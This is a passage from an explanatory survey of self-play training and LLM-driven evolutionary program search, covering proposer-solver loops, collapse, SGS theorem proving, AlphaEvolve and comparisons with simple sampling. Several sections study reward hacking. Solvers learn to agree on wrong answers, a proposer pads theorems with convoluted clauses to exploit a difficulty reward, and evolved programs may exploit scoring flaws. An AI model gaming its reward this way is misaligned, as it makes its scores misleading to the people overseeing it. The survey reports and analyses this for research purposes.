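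Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small, purpose-built language. It has 15 operators, such as addition and maximum, and two integer variables, so every valid expression has exactly one integer answer. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on the Python task and 0.53 on the small language.

| Proposer reward | Solver reward | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
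| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, all three runs with the gate improved greatly and all four without it collapsed, whatever the reward. Most surprisingly, accuracy in the third row rose from 0.14 to 0.67 even though neither role's reward used a program's real output. The loop still depended on an outside check, because Python had to confirm that each program ran and gave a stable output. The results also don't show whether the gains came from better reasoning or from simpler changes, such as learning the expected answer format.

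The runs without the gate failed for two reasons. A solver rewarded for agreement learned to give answers that agreed, whether or not they were correct. Within about 200 steps, the gap between its average reward and its true accuracy was close to 1, the largest possible. When the solver was rewarded for correct answers instead, the training data filled up with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or how Python displays decimals. When a program can print different results on different runs, comparing an answer with one of those results gives the solver little information.

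The small language gave different results because it can't produce ambiguous programs, which are part of what the gate is there to prevent. Solvers with a grounded reward therefore stayed near their starting score. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse, since a model can agree on wrong answers even when the problems are clear. The improvements with the gate on are less certain here than on Python. Each score comes from 150 test problems, which gives a standard error of about 0.04, so a rise from 0.53 to 0.60 could be partly chance, but a fall to 0.18 is too large for chance to explain.

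Without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed in fewer steps on Python with a grounded proposer, which has access to the truth, than with an intrinsic one. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts more easily settle on a shared answer, so the solver reaches empty agreement sooner.

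The speed difference is clear, but the explanation is less certain. The paper also argues that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous problems, which seems to conflict with that explanation. And in the small language, the run with the grounded proposer ended with the higher score, 0.38 against 0.18.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability under every reward they tested, but that may not hold in longer runs. A gate removes bad problems. It can't correct a reward that favors agreement on wrong answers to good problems. The majority-vote models of Shafayat and colleagues and of He and colleagues collapsed even on problems written by people, which ought to pass any reasonable gate. One of these models lasted about 1,000 steps before collapsing, longer than any of Pu and colleagues' runs.

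### Letting a few bad problems through

Pu and colleagues then let each program that failed the check enter the training data with a fixed probability. Programs that passed were always included. Both roles had intrinsic rewards.

With a 5% leak from the start, accuracy on the main test barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between reward and true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44. With a 20% leak, test accuracy was still 0.651, and with 40% it was 0.004. On a broader test that mixed several kinds of task, the score stayed slightly above its starting level even with a 40% leak. Someone who watched only a broad benchmark could therefore miss a complete collapse on the task the model was practising.

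The percentages measure the share of bad programs that pass the check, not the share of the training data that is bad. If half of the proposed programs are bad, a check that passes 5% of the bad ones leaves about 5% of the accepted programs bad. If 95% of the proposed programs are bad, the same check leaves almost half of the accepted programs bad. The check therefore has to be stricter when the proposer is worse.

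A 5% leak was nearly harmless when present from the start of training but did more damage when it began later. Pu and colleagues trained a model with a strict gate for 150 steps and then allowed the leak. The model kept pace with the strictly gated run until step 400. By step 450 its accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strictly gated run, and at step 500 it was 0.481 compared with 0.686. It is unclear why the timing mattered. The researchers found no benefit from loosening the gate to get a wider range of problems.

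Pu and colleagues did find a need for more variety. Late in the strictly gated run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs were entering the training data, mainly because few were of suitable difficulty. They recommend occasionally adding outside problems instead of weakening the check.

### Bringing in outside material

Even a few outside examples can make what a model writes more varied. Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 requests under various conditions and measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. Without examples, the highest scores were 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11.1 for GPT-5.5. Prompting with the whole of a pool of 175 human-written examples raised the score to 29.1, above the pool's own 20.0. The test didn't show whether training on the more varied requests works better. In Absolute Zero, starting from a collection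 of human programming problems gave higher programming scores at first, but these levelled off at about the same point as without the collection, and mathematics scores were lower.

Documents can supply answers as well as variety. In *SPICE* (2025), the proposer writes a problem based on a document from a large collection, and the solver has to answer without seeing the document. For example, if a chemistry article gives the heat released by a reaction, the problem could be to calculate it. Compared with R-Zero's proposer, this one is less likely to invent facts. It also has information that the solver lacks, whereas R-Zero's proposer and solver start as copies of one model with the same knowledge. *SPICE* reports better results than self-play without documents in both mathematics and general reasoning. The answers are still less certain than those computed by Python, because a document can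 be wrong and the proposer can misread it.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) gives both the proposer and the solver a search engine instead. The proposer writes questions that take different numbers of steps to answer. A two-step question might require finding out who designed a museum and then where that person was born. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, which pushes it towards questions with more steps. People don't write the questions or the answers, although they wrote most of the pages that the search engine finds.

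Real code repositories are an attractive source of programming problems because they contain large programs that already work. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, the proposer plants a bug in a repository, the system checks the bug for consistency, and the solver then tries to repair it. The original code is a known solution, and tests can check whether a repair has restored the program's behaviour.

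The method can also turn a failed repair attempt into a new problem that combines the original bug with the solver's mistake. These layered bugs resemble real software faults, which often take several connected changes to fix. They also adapt to the current solver because they come from its own errors.

Real code doesn't guarantee interesting problems, however. When the researchers simply asked the model to insert bugs, it made superficial changes to a single line, so the method of planting bugs affected how well training worked. A model that kept writing new bugs also did better than one that only practised repairing bugs saved from earlier self-play.

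All these sources help most on tasks with checkable answers, and Yu and colleagues find that most self-play research still focuses on such tasks. Creative writing and scientific hypotheses lack both an answer to check and a solve rate, so the proposer has no signal for whether a task is trivial or far too hard. It may then keep proposing tidy subjects that resemble its original training data. Documents could supply new subjects for a story, but they wouldn't provide a way to judge its quality.

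## Why long self-play runs stop improving

R-Zero's 4B model improved for three rounds and then got worse, while the accuracy of its labels fell. Some runs also stop improving when a proof checker or a test suite scores the attempts, so wrong labels can't explain every stall. The proposer may drift towards unhelpful problems, the solver's attempts may become too similar, further training may undo earlier gains, or the loop may run out of new material.

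### The proposer's problems stop helping

STP (Self-play Theorem Prover), which Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma introduced in 2025, applied proposer-solver training to proofs in Lean. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), a paper on another theorem prover, STP's proposer writes theorems just beyond the solver's current ability. The solver attempts these along with the original training theorems and learns from its successful proofs by expert iteration. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's new theorems tended to concentrate on particular topics, even though STP generated them from diverse theorems.

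A proposer rewarded only for difficulty can also make problems harder without making them more useful. For example, a theorem might state that n² + n is even for every whole number n. Adding "or n is prime, or n is greater than 1,000" makes the statement longer and may confuse the solver, but the proof still needs only the first part. Chen and Li (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that Dong and Ma used rules of thumb to filter out inelegant theorems.

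Dong and Ma then joined a larger Stanford team that replaced these rules with a model's judgement. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the team chose 3,323 Lean problems as fixed targets and tested how many a model could eventually solve. The problems range from school to undergraduate mathematics, and the team removed any that earlier provers found easy or that appeared to be false.

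Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), starts with three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs. One copy is the solver, one is the proposer, and the third is a guide that grades the proposer's problems. Each round has four steps:

1. For each target that the solver has never solved, the proposer writes a related but simpler problem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new problem, and Lean checks them.
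3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The proposer trains on a reward that combines difficulty with the guide's score.

If s is the solver's success rate on a new problem, the reward is

proposer reward = (1 − s) × guide score

The first factor becomes 0 if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The guide's score is

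guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the problem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. Suppose the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts at a problem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundancy. The reward is 0.75 × (4 + 1 + 1) = 4.5, before the system rescales the batch's rewards to between 0 and 1. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the guide's score 0, so a convoluted problem gets no reward even if its difficulty is ideal.

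The main run went through the targets more than 230 times and generated over 6 billion tokens, far more than earlier experiments of this kind. To estimate where each method would level off, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets solved at least once:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the number of attempts so far, R₀ is the initial share, M is the curve's midpoint and B determines how quickly the curve rises. A is the ceiling the share would approach with unlimited attempts.

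SGS had a ceiling 7% higher than that of the best version of reinforcement learning on the targets alone. It passed that version's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds and overtook STP after about a million attempts. After 200 rounds, the 7B model had solved more targets than a 671B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solves with four attempts at each. The comparison is useful but uneven, because the 7B model had trained on these problems and made about 1,600 attempts at each.

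Reinforcement learning alone never solved 1,346 of the targets in 4 million attempts. SGS solved almost 10% of these in 8 million attempts, and its progress on them was steady from the start. The researchers also tested versions of SGS with parts removed:

| Version | Does the proposer see unsolved targets? | Does the proposer train? | Guide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
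| No guide | Yes | Yes | No | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than having no guide, better than plain reinforcement learning |
| No target problems | No | Yes | No | No better than plain reinforcement learning |

Showing the proposer unsolved targets seems to have mattered most. The version with no target problems also lacked a guide, so it is best compared with the second row, where the proposer saw the targets but had no guide, and the solver did much better. The guide contributed less. The gap between 67.1% and 65.5% is not much larger than the 1.1-point standard deviation the researchers found by refitting the curve to random halves of the data. Full SGS's lead over the version without a guide throughout the run is better evidence that the guide helped.

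Without the guide, the proposer's problems got worse in a way that the usual measures would not show. Late in the run, it produced many more problems of usable difficulty than full SGS, but these helped the solver less. Over 80% of its problems had conclusions containing "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion was nearly ten times as long. In one example, both proposers started from an unsolved problem about the sides of a triangle. The guided proposer added an assumption about which sides were longer, which made a natural first case to prove, while the unguided one produced a convoluted set of alternatives.

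The guide succeeded partly because the researchers read the problems generated during a long test run, looked for flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalize them. The final instructions tell the guide to mark down complicated "or" conclusions, so it isn't surprising that these stayed rare. A proposer might still find a flaw that the instructions don't cover, and Bailey and colleagues expect that harder targets will require a guide that learns during training.

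Freezing the proposer is a simpler way to stop it from gaming its reward, and AlphaProof also used a fixed problem generator. But the SGS solver soon learned to solve the kinds of problem the frozen proposer could write. This left fewer useful problems, and the method became almost the same as training on the targets alone.

### The solver's attempts become too alike

Reinforcement learning makes successful outputs more likely, so it tends to reduce variety. Researchers track this with entropy:

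entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has a probability of 99%, it is only 0.08 bits. In entropy collapse, this number falls until the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

In proposer-solver training, the proposer also loses its reward when the solver collapses onto one approach. Suppose a solver can use two approaches to a problem, only one of which works, and uses each half the time. About four out of eight attempts will succeed. If it later uses one approach 99% of the time, all eight attempts will use that approach in 92% of cases, so they will usually all succeed or all fail. The SGS proposer receives no reward in either case.

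Bailey and colleagues saw this happen when they trained the solver with CISPO, a group-relative method like GRPO. The solver's entropy fell quickly, its solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the proposer stopped learning. The fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO with no proposer, so the self-written problems had not meaningfully raised it.

The rule in step 3 of SGS avoided this by skipping problems that the solver already solves more than half the time, so training doesn't keep strengthening approaches that already work well. Entropy still fell when the solver trained only on the targets, though more slowly than with CISPO. Adding the proposer's new problems kept it stable. The researchers suggest that new problems keep the solver's attempts varied, and that varied attempts in turn give the proposer a reward to learn from. They think CISPO could also work with a bonus for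 entropy or a penalty for moving far from the original model, but they didn't test this.

### Correct rewards don't prevent collapse

A model can also collapse when people write the problems and the reward comes from running the code. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. In one 200-step run, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps and then fell almost to zero, although the tasks and the reward had not changed. According to Lin, training first strengthens useful habits the model already has, then narrows it to a few brittle patterns and damages its general programming ability.

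One common safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model. Lin tested two such penalties in three consecutive stages of 50 steps. Nearly every run reached a pass@1 of between 94% and 100% at some point in each stage, but most ended far lower:

| Penalty | End of stage 1 | End of stage 2 | End of stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 75% | 22% |
| Constant | 7% | 10% | 8% |
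| Increasing at each stage | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Lin argues that the penalties did harm because they tied the model to the damaged version left by the previous stage. That can't explain the first stage, which had no damaged version before it. The readings are also noisy. The run without a penalty ended its first stage at 6%, but its second stage, which continued from that model, began at 63%.

The more reliable evidence comes from chains of ten 20-step stages, which Lin repeated with different random seeds. With plain REINFORCE, the 7B model finished at 11.8% accuracy on average. Early stopping raised this to 22.2%. It started each new stage from the best version of the model in the previous stage, and ended the new stage three steps after the point where the previous one had peaked. GRPO reached 20.7% without early stopping, although accuracy still fell by about 17 points from the peak to the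 end of each stage, as it did with REINFORCE. Using GRPO and early stopping together gave 17.0%, because one of the three chains collapsed in its final stage. With only three to five chains per method, it is hard to rank the successful methods.

Other models have trained on correct rewards for longer without collapsing. The model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on correct answers kept improving, and the SGS solver's pass@8 on its targets rose steadily. Since some runs with correct rewards collapse and others don't, the update rule and its settings probably matter a great deal.

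### There is nothing new to learn

A loop that avoids all these problems could still stall because the solver has already learned all it can from its own data. Two research groups have tried to measure this with what they call learnable information, but they define the term differently.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, use a recent measure called epiplexity. It starts from the idea that a good model of some data is a short description of it. Among all the models that a learner could build with a given size and computing budget, take the model P that minimizes

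|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is the information needed to specify the data X once the model is known. Epiplexity is the first term for the best model, and it represents the structure the learner can pick up. The second term represents what still looks random.

A page filled with the letter A and a page of random digits both have low epiplexity, the first because a tiny model describes it completely and the second because no model helps describe it. The most useful data lies in between, and where that is depends on the learner, since a coded message looks random to somebody who can't break the code.

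The researchers estimate epiplexity by training a model on the data and adding up how much easier each token becomes to predict. If the model gives a token a probability of 1/8 when it first sees the token and 1/2 after training, its loss on that token falls from 3 bits to 1, so the token adds 2 bits to the estimate.

Liu and colleagues applied this to Absolute Zero's three types of Python puzzle. Induction, in which the solver writes a program from examples, contained much more learnable information than the other two. They then followed a 3B model through nine iterations of self-play. On induction, the solver's average reward rose from −0.30 to −0.15, but epiplexity fluctuated between about 76,000 and 460,000 bits. On abduction, the solver's reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94 while the proposer's fell from −0.15 to −0.46. The solver's reward may therefore have risen partly because the problems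 became easier.

These results support the modest claim that reward alone doesn't show whether the data is still worth learning from. They don't establish the claim in the title, because the experiments never compared runs with rising and falling epiplexity to see which improved more. Some of the jumps may also come from the method, which makes several passes through the data and measures epiplexity at whichever pass gives the shortest total description. A small change in the data could therefore shift the measurement to a different pass. The researchers say that the measure is not yet widely validated and that some learnable structure may be irrelevant to the task.

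The paper proposes three remedies: use the improved solver to improve the proposer and the judge, increase the model's size or thinking time as the data gets richer, and have the proposer look for outside material that suits the solver's current weaknesses. It doesn't test any of them.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, measure instead how much each round adds to the one before. They train a small language model, with 160 million weights, on the questions and answers from one round. They then measure how well it predicts the text of the next:

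gain = average cost of the new round − average cost of the previous round

The cost is the average of −log P per token, so it is high for text that the small model finds surprising. If the small model matches the previous round's distribution exactly, the gain equals

KL(new ‖ previous) + entropy(new) − entropy(previous)

Suppose 90% of the problems in one round are algebra and 10% are geometry, and the next round has half of each. Counting only the choice of subject, the gain is 1.27 bits. Now suppose a round with half of each is followed by one that is all algebra. The data has changed only by losing the geometry problems. The KL divergence is 1 bit, but the entropy has fallen by 1 bit, so the gain is 0. A positive gain doesn't guarantee useful material, since nonsense would also be hard to predict.

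Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base. The gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked, and then stayed close to zero. Other warning signs, such as entropy and the variety of word sequences, fluctuated without giving a clear signal. On 500 held-out problems, the model's performance fell by every measure after the peak:

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem, in eight attempts |
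|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (gain reaches zero) | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 (accuracy peaks) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The gain also fell below a warning level of one-tenth its first value between one and four rounds before the peak in all six methods tested. This makes it a promising early warning that can be used without knowing the correct answers. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the decline, to which R-Zero's worsening labels may also contribute.

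Stopping training after two consecutive rounds below the warning level raised the 4B model's average mathematics score from 50.2 to 52.5. Giving more weight to surprising text during training raised it further to 53.6, and adding outside problems that resembled the model's failures raised it to 55.7. Unlike stopping, which can only preserve what the model has learned, the outside problems let it continue to improve.

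### What theory can guarantee

Chen and Li ask when a loop of this kind would never run out of theorems. They picture all theorems as points in a network, with links between theorems that any solver of a given type would find about equally hard. In each round, the proposer moves from known theorems to linked ones, the solver proves those it can, and a new solver trains on the results. They prove that the number of theorems within the solver's reach grows exponentially, under five assumptions:

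- The loop starts with some theorems whose proofs are known.
- After training on a set of theorems with proofs, the solver can prove all but a small fraction ε of similar theorems with a success rate of at least p.
- The solver's success rates on two linked theorems differ by at most p/2.
- The proposer can find every theorem linked to a given one.
- The network is infinite and so well connected that, for any finite group of theorems, the links leaving the group make up at least 1/κ of the total number of links its members have.

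If ε is less than 1/(2κ²), the number of provable theorems after t rounds is at least a constant times

[(1 − ε) ÷ (1 − 1/(2κ²))]^(2t)

With κ = 2 and ε = 5%, this lower bound grows by about 18% per round.

The assumptions exclude most of the failures seen in experiments. The second assumption requires training to succeed in every round, so the solver never collapses. The fifth assumption ensures that new theorems are always close to known ones. The proposer moves through the network by fixed probabilities and isn't trained on a reward, so it has none to exploit. Unlike the frozen proposer in SGS, which always started from the same targets, it starts from the newest theorems.

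Even exponential growth might produce only variations on the same arithmetic problem. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few links of one the solver can prove. If the network consists of dense clusters with few links between them, a proposer that moves at random can spend a long time in one cluster. They design a second proposer that favours links to different clusters and prove that it explores faster in one idealized type of network, but they report no experiments with it. Their framework also has no way to combine two theorems into a third, which is a large part of how mathematics grows.

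### Signs, causes and remedies

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems get longer and more convoluted, and solving more of them doesn't help with the targets | The proposer is exploiting a reward for difficulty | Show it unsolved targets and add a guide | A higher ceiling than plain reinforcement learning, mostly from the targets |
| The number of usable new problems shrinks | The solver has mastered what a frozen proposer can write | Train the proposer | A higher solve rate, even without a guide |
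| Entropy falls and solve rates pile up at 0 and 1 | The solver's attempts have become too alike | Skip problems that the solver solves more than half the time | Stable entropy in SGS |
| Accuracy rises quickly, then falls on the same tasks under a correct reward | Too much training on a narrow set of tasks | Penalties for moving away from a reference model | No protection |
| Same as above | Same as above | GRPO or early stopping | Better final accuracy, but some collapses remain |
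| A small model trained on the last round predicts the new one equally well | The loop is producing little new material | Stop training, or add outside problems | Stopping limits the decline, and outside problems bring further gains |

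## Evolving programs against an automatic score

Evolutionary program search avoids some of these failures because it usually leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so training can't make its answers less varied. But the archive can still fill with near-copies of one program, and programs can still get high scores by exploiting a mistake in the scoring.

### Setting up a run

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which can return several scores. The starting program has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. Special comment lines mark the code that the system may rewrite, and everything outside them stays fixed.

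Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the cycle that follows:

1. The system chooses a parent program from the archive, along with a few other programs for inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has supplied, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model reads the prompt and suggests edits, each consisting of a passage from the parent and its replacement.
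4. The system applies the edits and runs the new program through the evaluator, often beginning with easy tests so that poor programs fail quickly.
5. The new program goes into the archive with its scores.

The choice of parent matters. A search that always picks the best program may get stuck once the obvious improvements to it run out, while one that picks at random spends much of its time on bad programs. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, use rules that fall in between. One of them depends on a program's rank r, where the best program has rank 1:

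probability of being the parent = r^(−α) ÷ (sum of r^(−α) over all programs)

With four programs and α = 1, the probabilities are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. With α = 0 they are all 25%, and with a very large α the best program is almost always the parent. Another rule also depends on how many offspring a program already has. It multiplies a factor based on the score by 1/(1 + number of offspring), so a program with nine offspring gets a tenth of the weight of an equally good one with none.

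### Islands and niches

Even with a sensible selection rule, the descendants of one early success can soon fill most of the archive with variations on the same idea, because they score well and the system keeps choosing them as parents. If that idea can't be improved beyond a certain point, the search has lost the alternatives it could have developed instead.

One remedy is to divide the archive into islands, which are populations that evolve separately. The islands may start from the same program, but they receive different edits and tend to diverge. A program with a higher score on one island can't crowd out programs on the others. Some exchange is still useful, because otherwise an island could be stuck with a hopeless approach for the whole run. ShinkaEvolve occasionally moves programs between islands but keeps each island's best program in place, which helps keep the islands distinct.

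Another remedy, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into a grid by traits other than their score and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* gives program length and code complexity as examples of such traits. Suppose the best short program scores 80 and the best long one scores 70. A new short program that scores 75 would not enter the grid, because it is compared only with other short programs. The long program stays despite its lower score, and a later edit to it may produce a program that no edit to the short one would. AlphaEvolve's archive combines ideas from both methods.

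### FunSearch

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Their main test was the cap set problem. The goal is to find the largest collection of strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three strings have, at every position, either the same digit or three different digits. For example, 00, 11 and 22 can't all be in the collection. The largest collection of two-digit strings has four members, but mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six digits.

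The researchers wrote a fixed skeleton that starts with an empty collection and repeatedly adds the highest-priority string that doesn't break the rule. FunSearch evolved only the function that sets the priorities, starting with one that treated all strings alike. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of the function, ordered by score, and the model wrote the next. From time to time, the system emptied the worst half of its islands and restarted each with a copy of one of the best programs from the other half. FunSearch took on the order of a million samples to find a collection of 512 eight-digit strings, larger than any found before.

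Because the result was a short program, people could also learn from it. In a related problem with twelve coordinates, the researchers noticed that an evolved function treated the coordinates as four groups of three. They used this symmetry to construct better sets.

### AlphaEvolve's results

FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines and did not benefit from larger language models. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, does better with stronger models, and needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction for about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%.

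The most famous result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of real or complex numbers with 48 multiplications of single numbers. The ordinary way takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it twice handles the 4-by-4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method can also multiply larger matrices by treating them as 4-by-4 arrangements of blocks. For two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices there are five levels of blocks, and the saving over Strassen's method grows to 1 − (48/49)⁵, or about 10%.

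DeepMind describes this as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in 56 years, but only in this setting. Novikov and colleagues note that earlier methods used fewer than 49 multiplications but don't work on blocks. An earlier AI system had also found a method with 47, but it is valid only in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1.

AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by evolving a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent, which adjusts numbers step by step to reduce an error. The evaluator ran each candidate program from many random starting points and scored it on the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often it reached that number. A program could therefore earn a better score by becoming more reliable before it set any record. The evaluator also rounded the numbers in each method to whole or half numbers to make sure the method was exact.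 The successful program came after 15 rounds of edits, which added random noise and a penalty for numbers far from whole or half numbers, among other things. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14, matched it for 38 and fell short for 2.

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They tested it on matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. On both problems, the search did worse if it always gave the language model the original program instead of programs from the archive, or if the prompt left out background information. On matrix multiplication, the search also did worse when they used only a small language model, let the system change only one function, or stopped it from revising its own instructions. Each result is an average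 over three runs.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year after the first paper, describes uses well beyond mathematics. AlphaEvolve improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. On a problem in operating electricity grids, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a feasible solution from 14% to over 88%. It also suggested quantum processor circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs, and Google has used it to speed up the training of Gemini, the model that powers it. The company selected these successes and reports neither failures nor comparisons with simpler searches. But the uses are varied, and several brought measured gains over systems that specialists had already optimized. Google has offered AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update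 to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

### Packing 26 circles

Researchers often compare these systems on a puzzle that is easy to state: place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without any overlap, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A program returns the centre (x, y) and radius r of each circle. The evaluator checks that every circle is inside the square,

r ≤ x ≤ 1 − r and r ≤ y ≤ 1 − r,

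and that the centres of each pair of circles are at least as far apart as the sum of their radii. There are 325 pairs. A valid packing scores the sum of the radii, and an invalid one fails.

A person can get a fair score with little effort. Twenty-five circles of radius 0.1 fit in a 5-by-5 grid and score 2.5. The last circle, with a radius of 0.041, fits in a gap between four others and raises the score to 2.541.

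Evolved programs usually search for a packing instead of hard-coding one. One program in *EvoAlloc* (2026) tries five starting layouts, including a hexagonal pattern and concentric rings. It moves the circles' centres at random for up to 35,000 steps, makes finer adjustments, and then calculates the largest radii the centres allow. ShinkaEvolve's best program starts from a spiral and alternates between moving single circles and rotating whole rings.

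| Method | Programs or budget | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|
| Grid plus one small circle | By hand | 2.541 |
| Best known before AlphaEvolve | – | 2.634 |
| AlphaEvolve | Not published | 2.63586 |
| ShinkaEvolve | $20 | 2.63598 |
| OpenEvolve, average run | 200 programs | 2.547 |
| OpenEvolve, best of 40 runs | 8,000 programs | 2.623 |
| EvoX, average run | 200 programs | 2.614 |
| EvoX, best of 40 runs | 8,000 programs | 2.636 |

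OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and EvoX changes its search strategy as well as its programs during the run. ShinkaEvolve first passed AlphaEvolve's score on the puzzle with only 150 programs, but its lead is just 0.005%. The best systems' scores are now so close that the puzzle is a poor test of which is better.

The language model can matter more than the search around it. In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026), ShinkaEvolve scored no more than 2.26, worse than the grid, when it used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model.

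### Can simple sampling do as well?

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. In random sampling, the language model writes many programs independently, and the best one is kept. In sequential sampling, it writes a batch of programs, then is given a random selection of those that ran successfully and writes another batch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs as parents or uses islands or niches. Each method had a $20 budget for each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with similar prompts.

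| Problem | Better if | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
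| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.38093 | 0.38092 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Square of the ratio of longest to shortest distance | Lower | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
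| Circle packing | Higher | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems and AlphaEvolve on four. Random sampling matched or beat them on four and two problems, respectively. The simple methods finished in one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run more programs in parallel. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so small differences may be luck, but ShinkaEvolve clearly had no general advantage at this price.

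Evolution did win clearly on the second autocorrelation inequality, a problem about how evenly a function can overlap with a reversed copy of itself. ShinkaEvolve beat the old record, and neither form of sampling reached that record. AlphaEvolve beat all nine old records, while sequential sampling fell short of five, some by a lot. In the kissing problem, for example, sequential sampling found 438 spheres, against a previous record of 592.

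This doesn't prove that evolution made the difference, since ShinkaEvolve also fell short on four of those five. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, and it had help from the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who suggested most of the problems it made progress on and advised on how to set them up. The best evidence that evolution helps on hard problems is still DeepMind's own test, in which the kissing number search did worse without the archive. A fairer comparison would give sequential sampling the same budget and background as AlphaEvolve.

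Another reply is that evolutionary systems perform differently even with the same resources. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. This suggests that the details of the search matter, but a comparison among evolutionary systems can't show that any of them beats sampling.

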